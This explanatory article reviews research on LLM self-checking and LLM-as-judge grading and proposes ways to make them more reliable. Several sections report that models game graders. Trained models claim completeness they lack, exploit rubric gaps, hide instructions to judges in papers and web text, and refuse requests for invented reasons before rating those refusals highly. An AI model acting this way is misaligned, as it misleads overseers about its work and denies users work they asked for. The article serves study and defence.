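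The same study found that models became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer, particularly on questions they got wrong. Reasoning models may still be better calibrated than other models on average. Longer reasoning also doesn't always have this effect. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, GPT-5 had a better Brier score with high reasoning effort (0.121) than with low (0.141), although higher accuracy may explain part of that gain.

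### How often does reflection correct a mistake?

A review could also help by leading the model to change a wrong answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) became a standard reference for doubts about this. According to Kaddour and colleagues' summary, it found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and often performed worse when they tried.

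Developers have since trained reasoning models that often check their answers before finishing. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight such models. They marked every point where a model reached a possible answer and treated the text between consecutive answers as a reflection.

More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers, although the text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

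The share of mistakes that reflection fixes is higher than 2%, because many reflections follow a right answer and have nothing to fix. If first answers are right 75% of the time and reflection adds 2 points, it has corrected at least 8% of the wrong answers. That is still a small share, and a model that rarely changes its answer also confirms most of its mistakes. If the manager's model writes "let me check that" and arrives at 310 again, she has little reason to be more confident in the price.

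*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports an even weaker result for DeepSeek-R1. Checking after the first answer corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the formatting. A method with special training did better in *REIN* (2026), where reflection repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled only 22 of 2,454 right ones. It also withheld some answers, most of which came from wrong or unreliable drafts.

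*CritiCal* (2025) found that repeated self-critique helped more with mathematical reasoning than with factual questions. This matches what Lu and colleagues found for separate checks.

Examples of reflection may be more useful as training data than reflection is as a check on a model's answers. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on worked solutions containing either one or six candidate answers. The models trained on six were about 4 points more accurate, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and the models' own checks still contributed little.

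### What happens to confidence after a self-written checklist?

None of these experiments includes written criteria. No study found so far compares a model's stated confidence in an answer before and after it checks that answer against criteria it wrote. Any claim about how a self-written checklist affects calibration must therefore be inferred from other evidence.

The closest experiment is in *C2*, where Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested whether a model's own rubrics help it choose the better of two existing answers. Each of two 8-billion-parameter models wrote a rubric, and a version of the same model trained as a judge compared the answers with and without it. The pairs were deliberately difficult, with the worse answer written in a more attractive style. Kawabata and Sugawara measured how much the rubric changed the probability the judge assigned to the better answer.

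Most rubrics barely changed the judges' accuracy, which went from 50.3% to 48.3% for the judge built on Tulu 3 and from 61.0% to 62.4% for the one built on Qwen3. The results for good and poor rubrics show that the judges weren't ignoring them.

| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Poor rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3 | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

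The method itself produces part of the gap between good and poor rubrics. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the better answer from the worse one, so a rubric that favoured the right answer was more likely to count as good. Still, the drop below the no-rubric score shows that a model's own criteria can lead it to reject a correct answer it would otherwise have chosen.

This experiment provides little evidence about how confident a model becomes in its own work after ticking every item, because the judge hadn't written the answers and the researchers read its probabilities instead of asking it to state its confidence. A model checking its own work might become more confident after five ticks, or less confident, as Gemini did after reviewing its patches.

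In FeatureArc, a passing self-test justified only about two points of extra confidence. If a model there raised its confidence by ten points after a pass, about eight of those points would be unjustified. But nobody measured whether the agents became more confident after a pass, so the results don't show whether they gave it too much weight.

### Training models to state accurate confidence

Part of the overconfidence probably comes from what developers reward. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models, which score answers during training, often preferred confident answers whether or not they were right.

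Developers can instead reward accurate confidence, and the Brier score shows how. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on *q*, so the average penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and about 0.27 for stating 95%. Overstating confidence therefore doesn't help a model trained to minimise this penalty. Damani and colleagues' *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes one of several projects that add a reward for calibration to reinforcement learning.

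*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate its chance of solving a problem before it reasons, and the chance that its answer is right afterwards. On a mathematics test, training both estimates gave a 7-billion-parameter model 52.5% lower calibration error than the best method that trained only one. The model may only have learned to state numbers closer to its average accuracy.

Training of this kind requires ground truth. Mathematics problems come with answers, but few developers have thousands of van reports that an accountant has marked as sound or unsound. If they used the model's own grades instead, the model would learn to predict whether its work will pass its own check. Reports it gave 95% confidence could then pass that check exactly 95% of the time, but 95% could still be far too high an estimate of the chance that a report with old lease prices is sound.

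## How can a model's evaluation be manipulated?

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. One example is the feedback loop Pombal and colleagues warn about, in which a model learns from its own grades. It can happen without intent, because training and repeated revision favour whatever scores well, including answers given high scores by mistake.

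People can also manipulate a grader deliberately. A leasing company could hide text on its website telling AI models to rate its offers highly. An outsider has to find a weakness and get the model to read the text, but training involves grading thousands of answers and can expose the same weakness without anyone looking for it.

### Writing criteria that are easy to meet

Suppose a model gets a reward whenever its report meets a checklist it wrote. It can get more reward by writing better reports or by writing an easier checklist. If it replaces "use current prices" with "mention prices", a report with outdated prices can pass.

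*Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write a rubric for each request and then an answer. A separate model graded the answers. Half of the reward depended on how well the answer met the rubric the trained model wrote, and 30% on how well it met a reference rubric from an existing dataset.

The other 20% was for format. The model earned all of it for writing ten criteria and none for writing five or fewer or fifteen or more. Yu and colleagues added this rule because the model could otherwise raise its reward by writing a few trivial criteria. But the rule only counts criteria, so ten trivial ones would still earn the full 20%.

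They also trained versions with only one of the two rubrics. The table shows each version's average score on three tests of instruction following. The last column shows how accurately another model judged existing answers when it used that version's rubrics.

| Rubric used for the reward | Instruction-following score | Accuracy of a judge using its rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.2 | 71.7% |
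| Reference only | 56.8 | 74.6% |
| Self-written only | 57.2 | 68.1% |
| Both | 57.9 | 73.6% |

Rewarding the model only for meeting its own criteria improved its answers by 4 points, about as much as using the reference rubric did. But this training made its rubrics less useful for judging other answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that the rubrics had become cues for the model's own writing rather than good general standards.

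The criteria don't seem to have become trivial. If they had, the model's answers would have met nearly all of them. On IFEval, one of the tests, the self-written-only version scored 69.0 out of 100 for meeting its own criteria, and the reference-only version scored 68.7 for meeting its own. However, training lasted only about 90 steps, and the requests stated many of their requirements, such as a word limit. A less specific request, such as one for a report on vans, gives a model much more freedom to choose easy criteria.

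Other projects guard against similar problems. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) notes that a model's criteria stop providing a useful reward once all its answers meet them. *ARCO* (2026) keeps a rubric-writing model close to its original wording, because training could otherwise push it towards meaningless text. *EvoRubrics* (2026) ties new criteria to existing rubrics so that the new ones don't become arbitrary. In *EvoRubric* (2026), one model writes the answers and new criteria, but the base criteria and the grader stay fixed. These precautions show that developers expect such problems, but not how often they occur.

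### How a score can rise while answers get worse

A model can also exploit gaps in criteria that it didn't write, some of them accidental. In an example from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks because the rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris as the capital of France.

A rubric that adds up points can also reward the wrong answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy criteria in such a rubric can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose a rubric for the van report gives 4 points for current prices and 1 point for each of six easy items, such as clear headings. A report with old prices and all six easy items would score 6 out of 10, while one with current prices and only one easy item would score 5.

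Group relative policy optimization is a common way to train on such scores. The model writes several answers to the same request, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Suppose four answers score 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, for an average of 0.6. The first is above average, but 0.3 of its score is for something it doesn't contain. Its correct score is 0.4, the lowest of the four and below the corrected average of 0.525. The grading mistake has made training reinforce the worst answer. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes how a single mistaken award can cause this reversal.

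*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured how much of what a model learns comes from grading mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with automatically generated rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agreed its answers didn't meet.

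| Grader during training | Medical: new credit rejected | Science: new credit rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of new medical credit that the panel judged undeserved eventually reached nearly two-thirds. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Undeserved credit also grew for larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

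GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but both graders made the same kinds in similar proportions. In 36% of the cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the one required.

The stronger grader didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. After a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the three panel models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of requests when they judged with the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

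One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only about 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It's much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. This evidence is correlational, and "worse" here means judged worse by three models. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the criteria, although those criteria also mostly reward including content.

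### Credit for content that isn't there

Fan and Yoon tested whether a grader's verdict depends on the content a criterion requires. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything needed to meet one criterion, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%.

When GPT-5.5 deleted the general statements instead, the two graders still gave 93.1% and 95.0% of the credit. The required content therefore did affect their verdicts, but most of the credit didn't depend on it. These results may overstate the problem if GPT-5.5 sometimes left in some of the required content.

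In one case, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer said only that guidelines differ by region, but the grader marked the criterion as met. When Fan and Yoon trained a model against either of these two graders, its reward rose while its scores from a panel of stronger models fell.

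Training can also teach a model to claim it has done the work instead of doing it. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing small models for reinforcement learning on science questions. In the first, the small model imitated finished answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric. In the second, the small model wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's predictions for each next token. Qwen3-32B then graded both during reinforcement learning.

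Answers from the imitation-trained models increasingly included statements that they were correct, complete or in line with the rubric. When a task asked for a physics derivation, the imitation-trained model's answer described the derivation it had supposedly provided, claimed to be thousands of words long, and received full marks. The other model's answer contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

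Wang and colleagues used keywords to flag suspicious answers and had Qwen3-32B grade them again, this time with instructions to quote supporting text and not give credit for claims alone. The last row of the table comes from a separate run, in which the imitation-trained model gave outlines of what an answer should include.

| Preparation | Flagged answers | Original score | Score after regrading |
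|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating finished answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Learning from token predictions | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| Imitating finished answers, separate run | 42.6% | 0.677 | 0.362 |

In the first row, flagged answers lost about 0.57 points on average. Most of that loss came from the new grading instructions, and checking the quotations lowered the overall score only from 0.422 to 0.404. So the same grader could detect many of the empty claims once its instructions warned against them.

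The small drop in the second row is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 1.7% of answers were flagged, and the rest kept their original scores, so the average could hardly fall. When GPT-4o-mini later looked for supporting text in every answer on a smaller test set, it also scored the second method higher, but by a much narrower margin.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the imitation-trained model first learned to make these claims from the larger model, which was instructed to maximise its rubric score. In the separate run, they removed that instruction, and the model found a different shortcut. When asked why a type of computer drive doesn't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide an explanation and an example, but gave neither. The grader gave the answer 30 out of 30.

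### Empty answers and hidden instructions

Some models used as judges accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten very short or formulaic answers and found that GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone as correct in up to 35% of cases. Judges that the researchers trained to resist such answers accepted almost none, so the weakness isn't inherent in using a model as a judge.

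An answer can also contain instructions addressed to the judge. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text that a model should only read or assess changes how it behaves. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which such attacks succeeded 27% to 44% of the time on leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and 50% to 68% of the time on open models. These models are old as of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to current judges. The survey also cites a test of 12 models in which rewording the judge's prompt changed its resistance to attacks by up to 40 percentage points, so a success rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

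Some journals and conferences use AI to help review papers, and some authors have tried to manipulate these reviews by hiding instructions in their manuscripts where a human reader wouldn't notice them. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a July 2025 audit that found such text in 18 preprints, though the audit doesn't show that it got any paper accepted. In experiments cited by *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), hidden instructions pushed acceptance scores close to 100% in the most susceptible models. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, classified the practice as research misconduct in its 2026 policy.

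Authors can also raise an AI reviewer's score without hiding anything. *When AI reviews science* (2026) lists methods that include adding praise and keywords, imitating an academic style, and overstating conclusions. In one experiment in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, researchers repeatedly rewrote papers in response to AI reviewers' feedback without changing the scientific evidence. This succeeded 75.1% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. In another study, rewriting raised scores by 0.45 points.

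A conference can't reasonably ban clearer writing the way it can ban hidden instructions. Some of the increase in score may be deserved, since a clearer paper is more useful to readers. An honest author could accidentally exploit the same weakness by revising a paper until an AI reviewer gives it a high score.

### When training finds the weakness

Training can produce answers that look designed to deceive a judge, even if nobody intended this. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judge models to imitate the scores of a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then used the small judges to train other models and had GPT-OSS-120B score the results.

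Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Models trained with the immediate judges earned rising rewards, but their scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell, which made the reward hacking easy to detect. Models trained with the reasoning judges scored very well with GPT-OSS-120B too. The researchers read these models' answers and found that they had learned to decline requests for invented reasons and then assess their own refusals as appropriate.

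The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. In a creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much more capable models, including o4-mini. The researchers had already added a rule to the judges' prompt to discourage answers written only to score highly, after seeing such answers in preliminary experiments.

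People found the problem here by reading the answers. Two stronger judges missed it, although a panel of stronger judges did expose the problem in the rubric experiments described earlier.

Training reinforced the Llama model's refusals because they scored well. Nobody instructed the model to deceive a judge, and the experiment doesn't show that it had any aim of its own. A misconduct policy can deter a researcher from hiding text in a paper, but it has no effect on what training reinforces. The score is equally misleading in both cases.

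### What changes when one model holds all three roles

In most of these experiments, one model wrote the answers and a different model graded them, so separating the roles doesn't remove the weaknesses. But some weaknesses may get worse when the same model writes the criteria, does the work, and grades it. For example, writing an easier checklist helps a model pass only if its work is graded against that checklist.

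Letting the author and judge roles share a conversation can also inflate the grades. In an early experiment, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 in both roles. The author revised each of 23 college application essays five times using the judge's feedback. People had written the rubric, and three people graded every version.

The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Revision alone produced this reward hacking, without any training. Another instance of GPT-3.5, which saw only one version at a time, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflated scores can't be explained just by GPT-3.5 having lower standards than people.

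When the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores were clearly too high. When they saw different numbers, the gap between the judge's scores and people's was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. Grammar and punctuation were the only criteria on which people and the judge both saw continued improvement. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human scores rose in later rounds, so a stronger model may be less prone to this, though both models tested are now old.

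Self-grading can still help in training. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on HealthBench using the model's own grades, which were based on criteria written by people. GPT-4.1 then scored the results, and the best version reached 0.500 on the benchmark's hard questions, higher than GPT-5. 82.5% of the answers improved on the original model's. But Liu and colleagues' Llama model misled the same judge, so GPT-4.1's high scores don't rule out reward hacking.

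False claims of success may also be more persuasive when a model grades its own work. If the manager's model ends its report by saying that every figure has a source, it reads that claim again when it checks the report. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest the model would be more lenient because the report appears as its own earlier turn. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of false claims together with this leniency.

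Hidden instructions could also affect all three roles. If the model reads the leasing company's website during its research, hidden text there could lead it to recommend that company, leave out a criterion about comparing suppliers, and then overlook the missing comparison when it grades the report. A separate grader given only the report and the manager's own checklist wouldn't read the website, but the model could have copied the company's claims into the report.

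## What makes a self-check more reliable?

The manager can improve the checklist, improve the grading, or leave both alone and find out how far a pass can be trusted. Gaps in the checklist and lenient grading are separate problems, so fixing one does little to fix the other.

### Attacking the checklist before using it

A good way to find a gap in a checklist is to write a bad answer that meets it. Yang and colleagues automate this in *Rubric Armor*. A model first writes criteria from the request. It then writes an answer intended to meet every criterion while failing the task, and names the fault. A separate grader confirms that the answer meets every criterion, and a quality judge, which doesn't see the criteria, confirms that the fault is real and serious. The model then revises the criteria. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer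 finds the other valid criteria intact. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

Suppose the attack on the manager's checklist produces a report that compares the cost of leasing the vans for three years with the cost of owning them for ten. The report meets the item "compare total costs", so the model changes the item to "compare total costs over the same period".

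Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs that other systems had written. Repairing the rubrics raised the average accuracy of the verdicts from 70.1% to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. The rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. Accuracy rose to just 71.7% when the model described possible faults in its rubric without writing out the bad answer. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric takes less computation, but it gives little of the benefit.

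How much repair helps also depends on the model. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively better, repair improved Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's rubrics from 62.1% to 73.6%, but GLM-5.1's only from 85.4% to 86.3%.

Repaired rubrics also worked better as training rewards. Three small models trained with them gained 2.0 to 3.3 points on HealthBench's hard questions, compared with 0.2 to 0.7 points with the unrepaired rubrics. The training did not use HealthBench's criteria, but the grader was GPT-4.1, which other trained models have misled.

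RubricArmor needs several model calls per round for every request, and it still leaves 23% of the pairs misjudged. It also uses one model as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If that model treats the old lease prices as current, nothing would lead it to flag them as a fault, and it would reject the objection if another model raised it. The method can find a requirement that the model overlooked or worded loosely, but probably not one that depends on a fact the model lacks.

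### Keeping criteria that go with right answers

Known answers can help sort useful criteria from useless ones. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, a small Qwen3 model attempts each mathematics problem several times and also writes criteria for good reasoning. A separate model checks which attempts meet which criteria. Training uses a criterion only if some attempts meet it and others don't, and if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with a correct final answer. The Qwen3 model also earns a reward based on the share of its criteria that meet both conditions.

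Suppose four of eight attempts are right. Three of the right attempts and one of the wrong ones meet the criterion "tests the result on a simple case". The correlation between meeting this criterion and being right is 0.5, so the criterion is kept. All eight attempts meet "states the final answer clearly", so that criterion is dropped because it doesn't help distinguish right attempts from wrong ones.

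The researchers compared this method with training on final answers alone, using two model sizes and seven tests. Scores rose in 11 of the 14 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in two. The changes ranged from −1.8 to +3.1 points. These scores measure how well the model solves problems, so they don't show how many wrong answers its criteria would catch. The method also takes more training time, and nobody has tested it on work that has no known answer.

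The manager can't train a model, but she could use the same filter by hand. If she has ten old van reports and knows which ones led to bad decisions, she can drop any item that every report met, good or bad. Ten reports are too few to choose items by small differences.

### Who writes the criteria, and when

People can also supply some of the criteria. On RubricBench, two randomly chosen human-written criteria raised one judge's accuracy from about 57% to 75%. That is larger than RubricArmor's average gain, although the benchmarks differ. The manager could write two criteria in a few minutes, and one could be "every price comes from this month's price list". But she has to know what matters, and she may be using the model because she lacks that knowledge.

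She can also have the model write its checklist before it starts the report, and keep a copy herself, so that the model can't tailor the items to the finished report.

But even when the criteria are fixed early, they can share a misunderstanding with the report, because the model has the same outdated prices before and after it writes the report. Criteria that aren't tailored to an answer can also be weak. In RubricArmor, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the starting rubrics from the request alone, and they identified the better answer in only 53.7% of JudgeBench's reasoning pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

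A fixed list also excludes requirements that people notice only when they read the work. One compromise is to allow additions but no deletions or rewording. If the work has to meet every item, an addition can make the list harder to pass but never easier.

### Changing the grader

The easiest way to reduce bias in grading is to start a fresh conversation, which made one grader much better at telling its own correct patches from its wrong ones. Using a judge from another model family removes more of the bias, and a panel of judges reduced but didn't eliminate GPT-5's leniency towards its own programs. But a model that lacks a fact it needs will still lack it in a fresh conversation, and another model may lack it too.

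It can also help to have models compare answers on one quality at a time instead of choosing an overall winner. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, with only a change of prompt. They measured the bias on pairs of answers that two other models had scored about equally, so the result shows that judges became fairer between similar answers, but not that they caught more mistakes.

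With a panel of judges, a statistical correction can reduce the bias further. In *UDA*, Zhang and colleagues start with a chess-style rating system, in which each comparison changes the ratings of the two models that wrote the answers. A small neural network adjusts how much each result changes the ratings, partly according to how closely each answer resembles the judge's own. They train the network without human labels to bring each judge's ratings closer to the panel's average.

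On the researchers' own set of requests, judges' self-ratings ranged from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average. The correction narrowed that range to between 15% below and 4% above, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But the correction preserves or strengthens any bias that most of the judges share, and it can make an unusually accurate judge slightly worse. The method also ranks models, so the manager can't use it to check whether one report is sound.

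### Solving the task before judging the answer

A grader can also solve the task and use its own solution as a reference. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eleven judge models and answers from three weaker models. Without a reference, every judge marked too many answers as correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average.

Lack of knowledge was only part of the reason. Even when strong judges had answered an exam question correctly, they scored only about 60% at recognising another model's wrong answer to it. They had the knowledge to reject the answer but often didn't use it. A reference makes the judge compare the answer with what it already worked out. On the difficult exam questions in MMLU-Pro, judging with a reference beat ordinary judging once the judge could answer more than half of the questions itself. Lin and colleagues expect that threshold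 to differ on other tests.

With this method, the verdict depends heavily on the judge's own solution. If that solution is wrong, the judge may reject a correct answer that doesn't match it, or accept a wrong answer that contains the same error.

That second risk is much greater in self-assessment than in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where other models had written the answers. The models in the medical-image study mostly repeated their errors when they answered afresh, so using their new answers as references would have confirmed most of the mistakes. Solving the problem again is more useful for catching an accidental slip, such as a mistake in adding up the van costs, than for catching outdated prices.

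### Measuring what a pass is worth

After these improvements, the manager still doesn't know how far to trust a pass. She can find out by testing the check on reports whose quality she knows. An accountant marks a set of the model's reports as sound or unsound, and the model checks each one exactly as it would in normal use.

The accountant shouldn't see the model's verdicts before giving their own. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which can bias their labels towards it and make the judge look more accurate than it is.

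Suppose 60 of 100 unsound reports pass. The false-pass rate is 60%, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.096

or about 10 points either way. Suppose also that 95 of 100 sound reports pass, and that 70% of the model's reports are sound. These are the rates of the earlier invented example, so the manager should replace the model's "95%" with 79%. If the true false-pass rate were 50%, the figure would be 82%, and if it were 70%, the figure would be 76%.

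The 70% has to come from a random sample of the model's reports. A collection with 100 reports of each kind, chosen for the test, doesn't show how common sound reports are. Without a random sample, the manager can estimate the figure from the share of reports that pass. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians developed for medical screening:

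accuracy = (share of all answers that pass − false-pass rate) / (share of right answers that pass − false-pass rate)

If 84.5% of all reports pass, the model's accuracy works out to (0.845 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.70, so reporting the raw 84.5% would overstate it by 14.5 points.

The corrected estimate is much less certain than one from a random sample. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 77% if the false-pass rate is 50%, and 58% if it is 70%. A pass would then justify anywhere from 65% to 86% confidence. The formula divides by the gap between the two pass rates, so it magnifies small measurement errors more when the check is worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

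Too few labels can make the correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one dataset had only three labelled examples of recommended items missing from the catalogue, and three of its four corrected percentages came out below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled examples for each of two conditions, and the corrected difference between the conditions could have been anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 20 in the other.

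Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the range for a model's accuracy to under 10 percentage points. That example is unusually favourable because the estimated accuracy is zero and the range can't extend below zero. In the manager's case, 200 labels split equally between sound and unsound reports would leave a margin of about 12 points either way, however many unlabelled reports the model checked.

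A simpler method is to have the accountant review 100 randomly chosen reports that passed. If 79 are sound, a pass justifies about 79% confidence, give or take 8 points. This figure needs no correction, but it applies only while the mix of easy and hard jobs stays the same. The manager can recalculate for a harder mix using the two separate pass rates, as long as those rates don't change.

### When to measure again

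The rates often change. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged the reasoning of two older models on exam questions, with the final answers removed. The table gives the share of wrong answers that Mistral Large passed. The last two columns combine these rates with the shares of right answers that passed to show how much confidence a pass would justify if 70% of all the answers judged were right.

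| Subject | Gemma 3 12B: wrong answers passed | Qwen 2.5 7B: wrong answers passed | Gemma: confidence after a pass | Qwen: confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49% | 43% | 81% | 84% |
| Biology | 65% | 61% | 73% | 79% |
| Law | 72% | 66% | 74% | 75% |
| Engineering | 36% | 20% | 82% | 88% |

The same judge, with the same instructions, passed 20% of wrong answers in one case and 72% in another. Many of the rates are uncertain by 5 to 15 points, which is too little to explain the gap.

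Correcting a judge's verdicts on one model with rates measured on another can be worse than making no correction. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 13 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models with rates measured on Qwen's answers, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind. Qwen's rates didn't fit Gemma because the judge had passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. A different correction, which used labelled answers from each model, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

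Researchers sometimes have to assume that a model's accuracy on labelled examples carries over to other cases. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model decided whether pairs of items from different paper reviews were similar. On labelled pairs, it was right about 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. Some of these compared two human reviewers, which none of the labelled pairs did, so the researchers had to assume the rates still applied. They call this assumption plausible but untested.

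The manager should therefore repeat the measurement whenever the model, the kind of task or the checklist changes. A new model makes different mistakes, and a new checklist covers different ones. A new version of the model may also be more accurate overall but make mistakes that are harder to catch.

The sample should include work that the model has just written, checked in the same kind of conversation as in normal use. A sample of programs written by unrelated models would have made GPT-5's self-check look about 20 times as strict as it was. If the model normally revises its reports until they pass, the manager should measure the accuracy of the finished reports instead, because they all pass and so a pass can't distinguish accurate reports from inaccurate ones.

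### Why use self-checks at all?

Even a check with a 60% false-pass rate can help the manager decide what to read. In the invented example, 155 of 1,000 answers fail the check. By reading those 155, the manager would find 120 wrong answers, compared with about 47 in a random sample of the same size. Real checks can be much less useful. In FeatureArc, a failing self-test was only a weak sign that the work was wrong.

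Self-checks are also cheap. In their study of self-preference, Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. A check this cheap can pay for itself even if it catches only a few errors, as long as nobody trusts the remaining answers more than the evidence supports.

Without a self-check, there is often no check at all. Most users have no hidden tests, and an accountant can't review every draft. Outside feedback helps, as it did when coding agents learned that their work had failed hidden tests. But outside checks can also be wrong. Hidden tests can conflict with the specification, and an accountant using last year's price list would approve the van report too.
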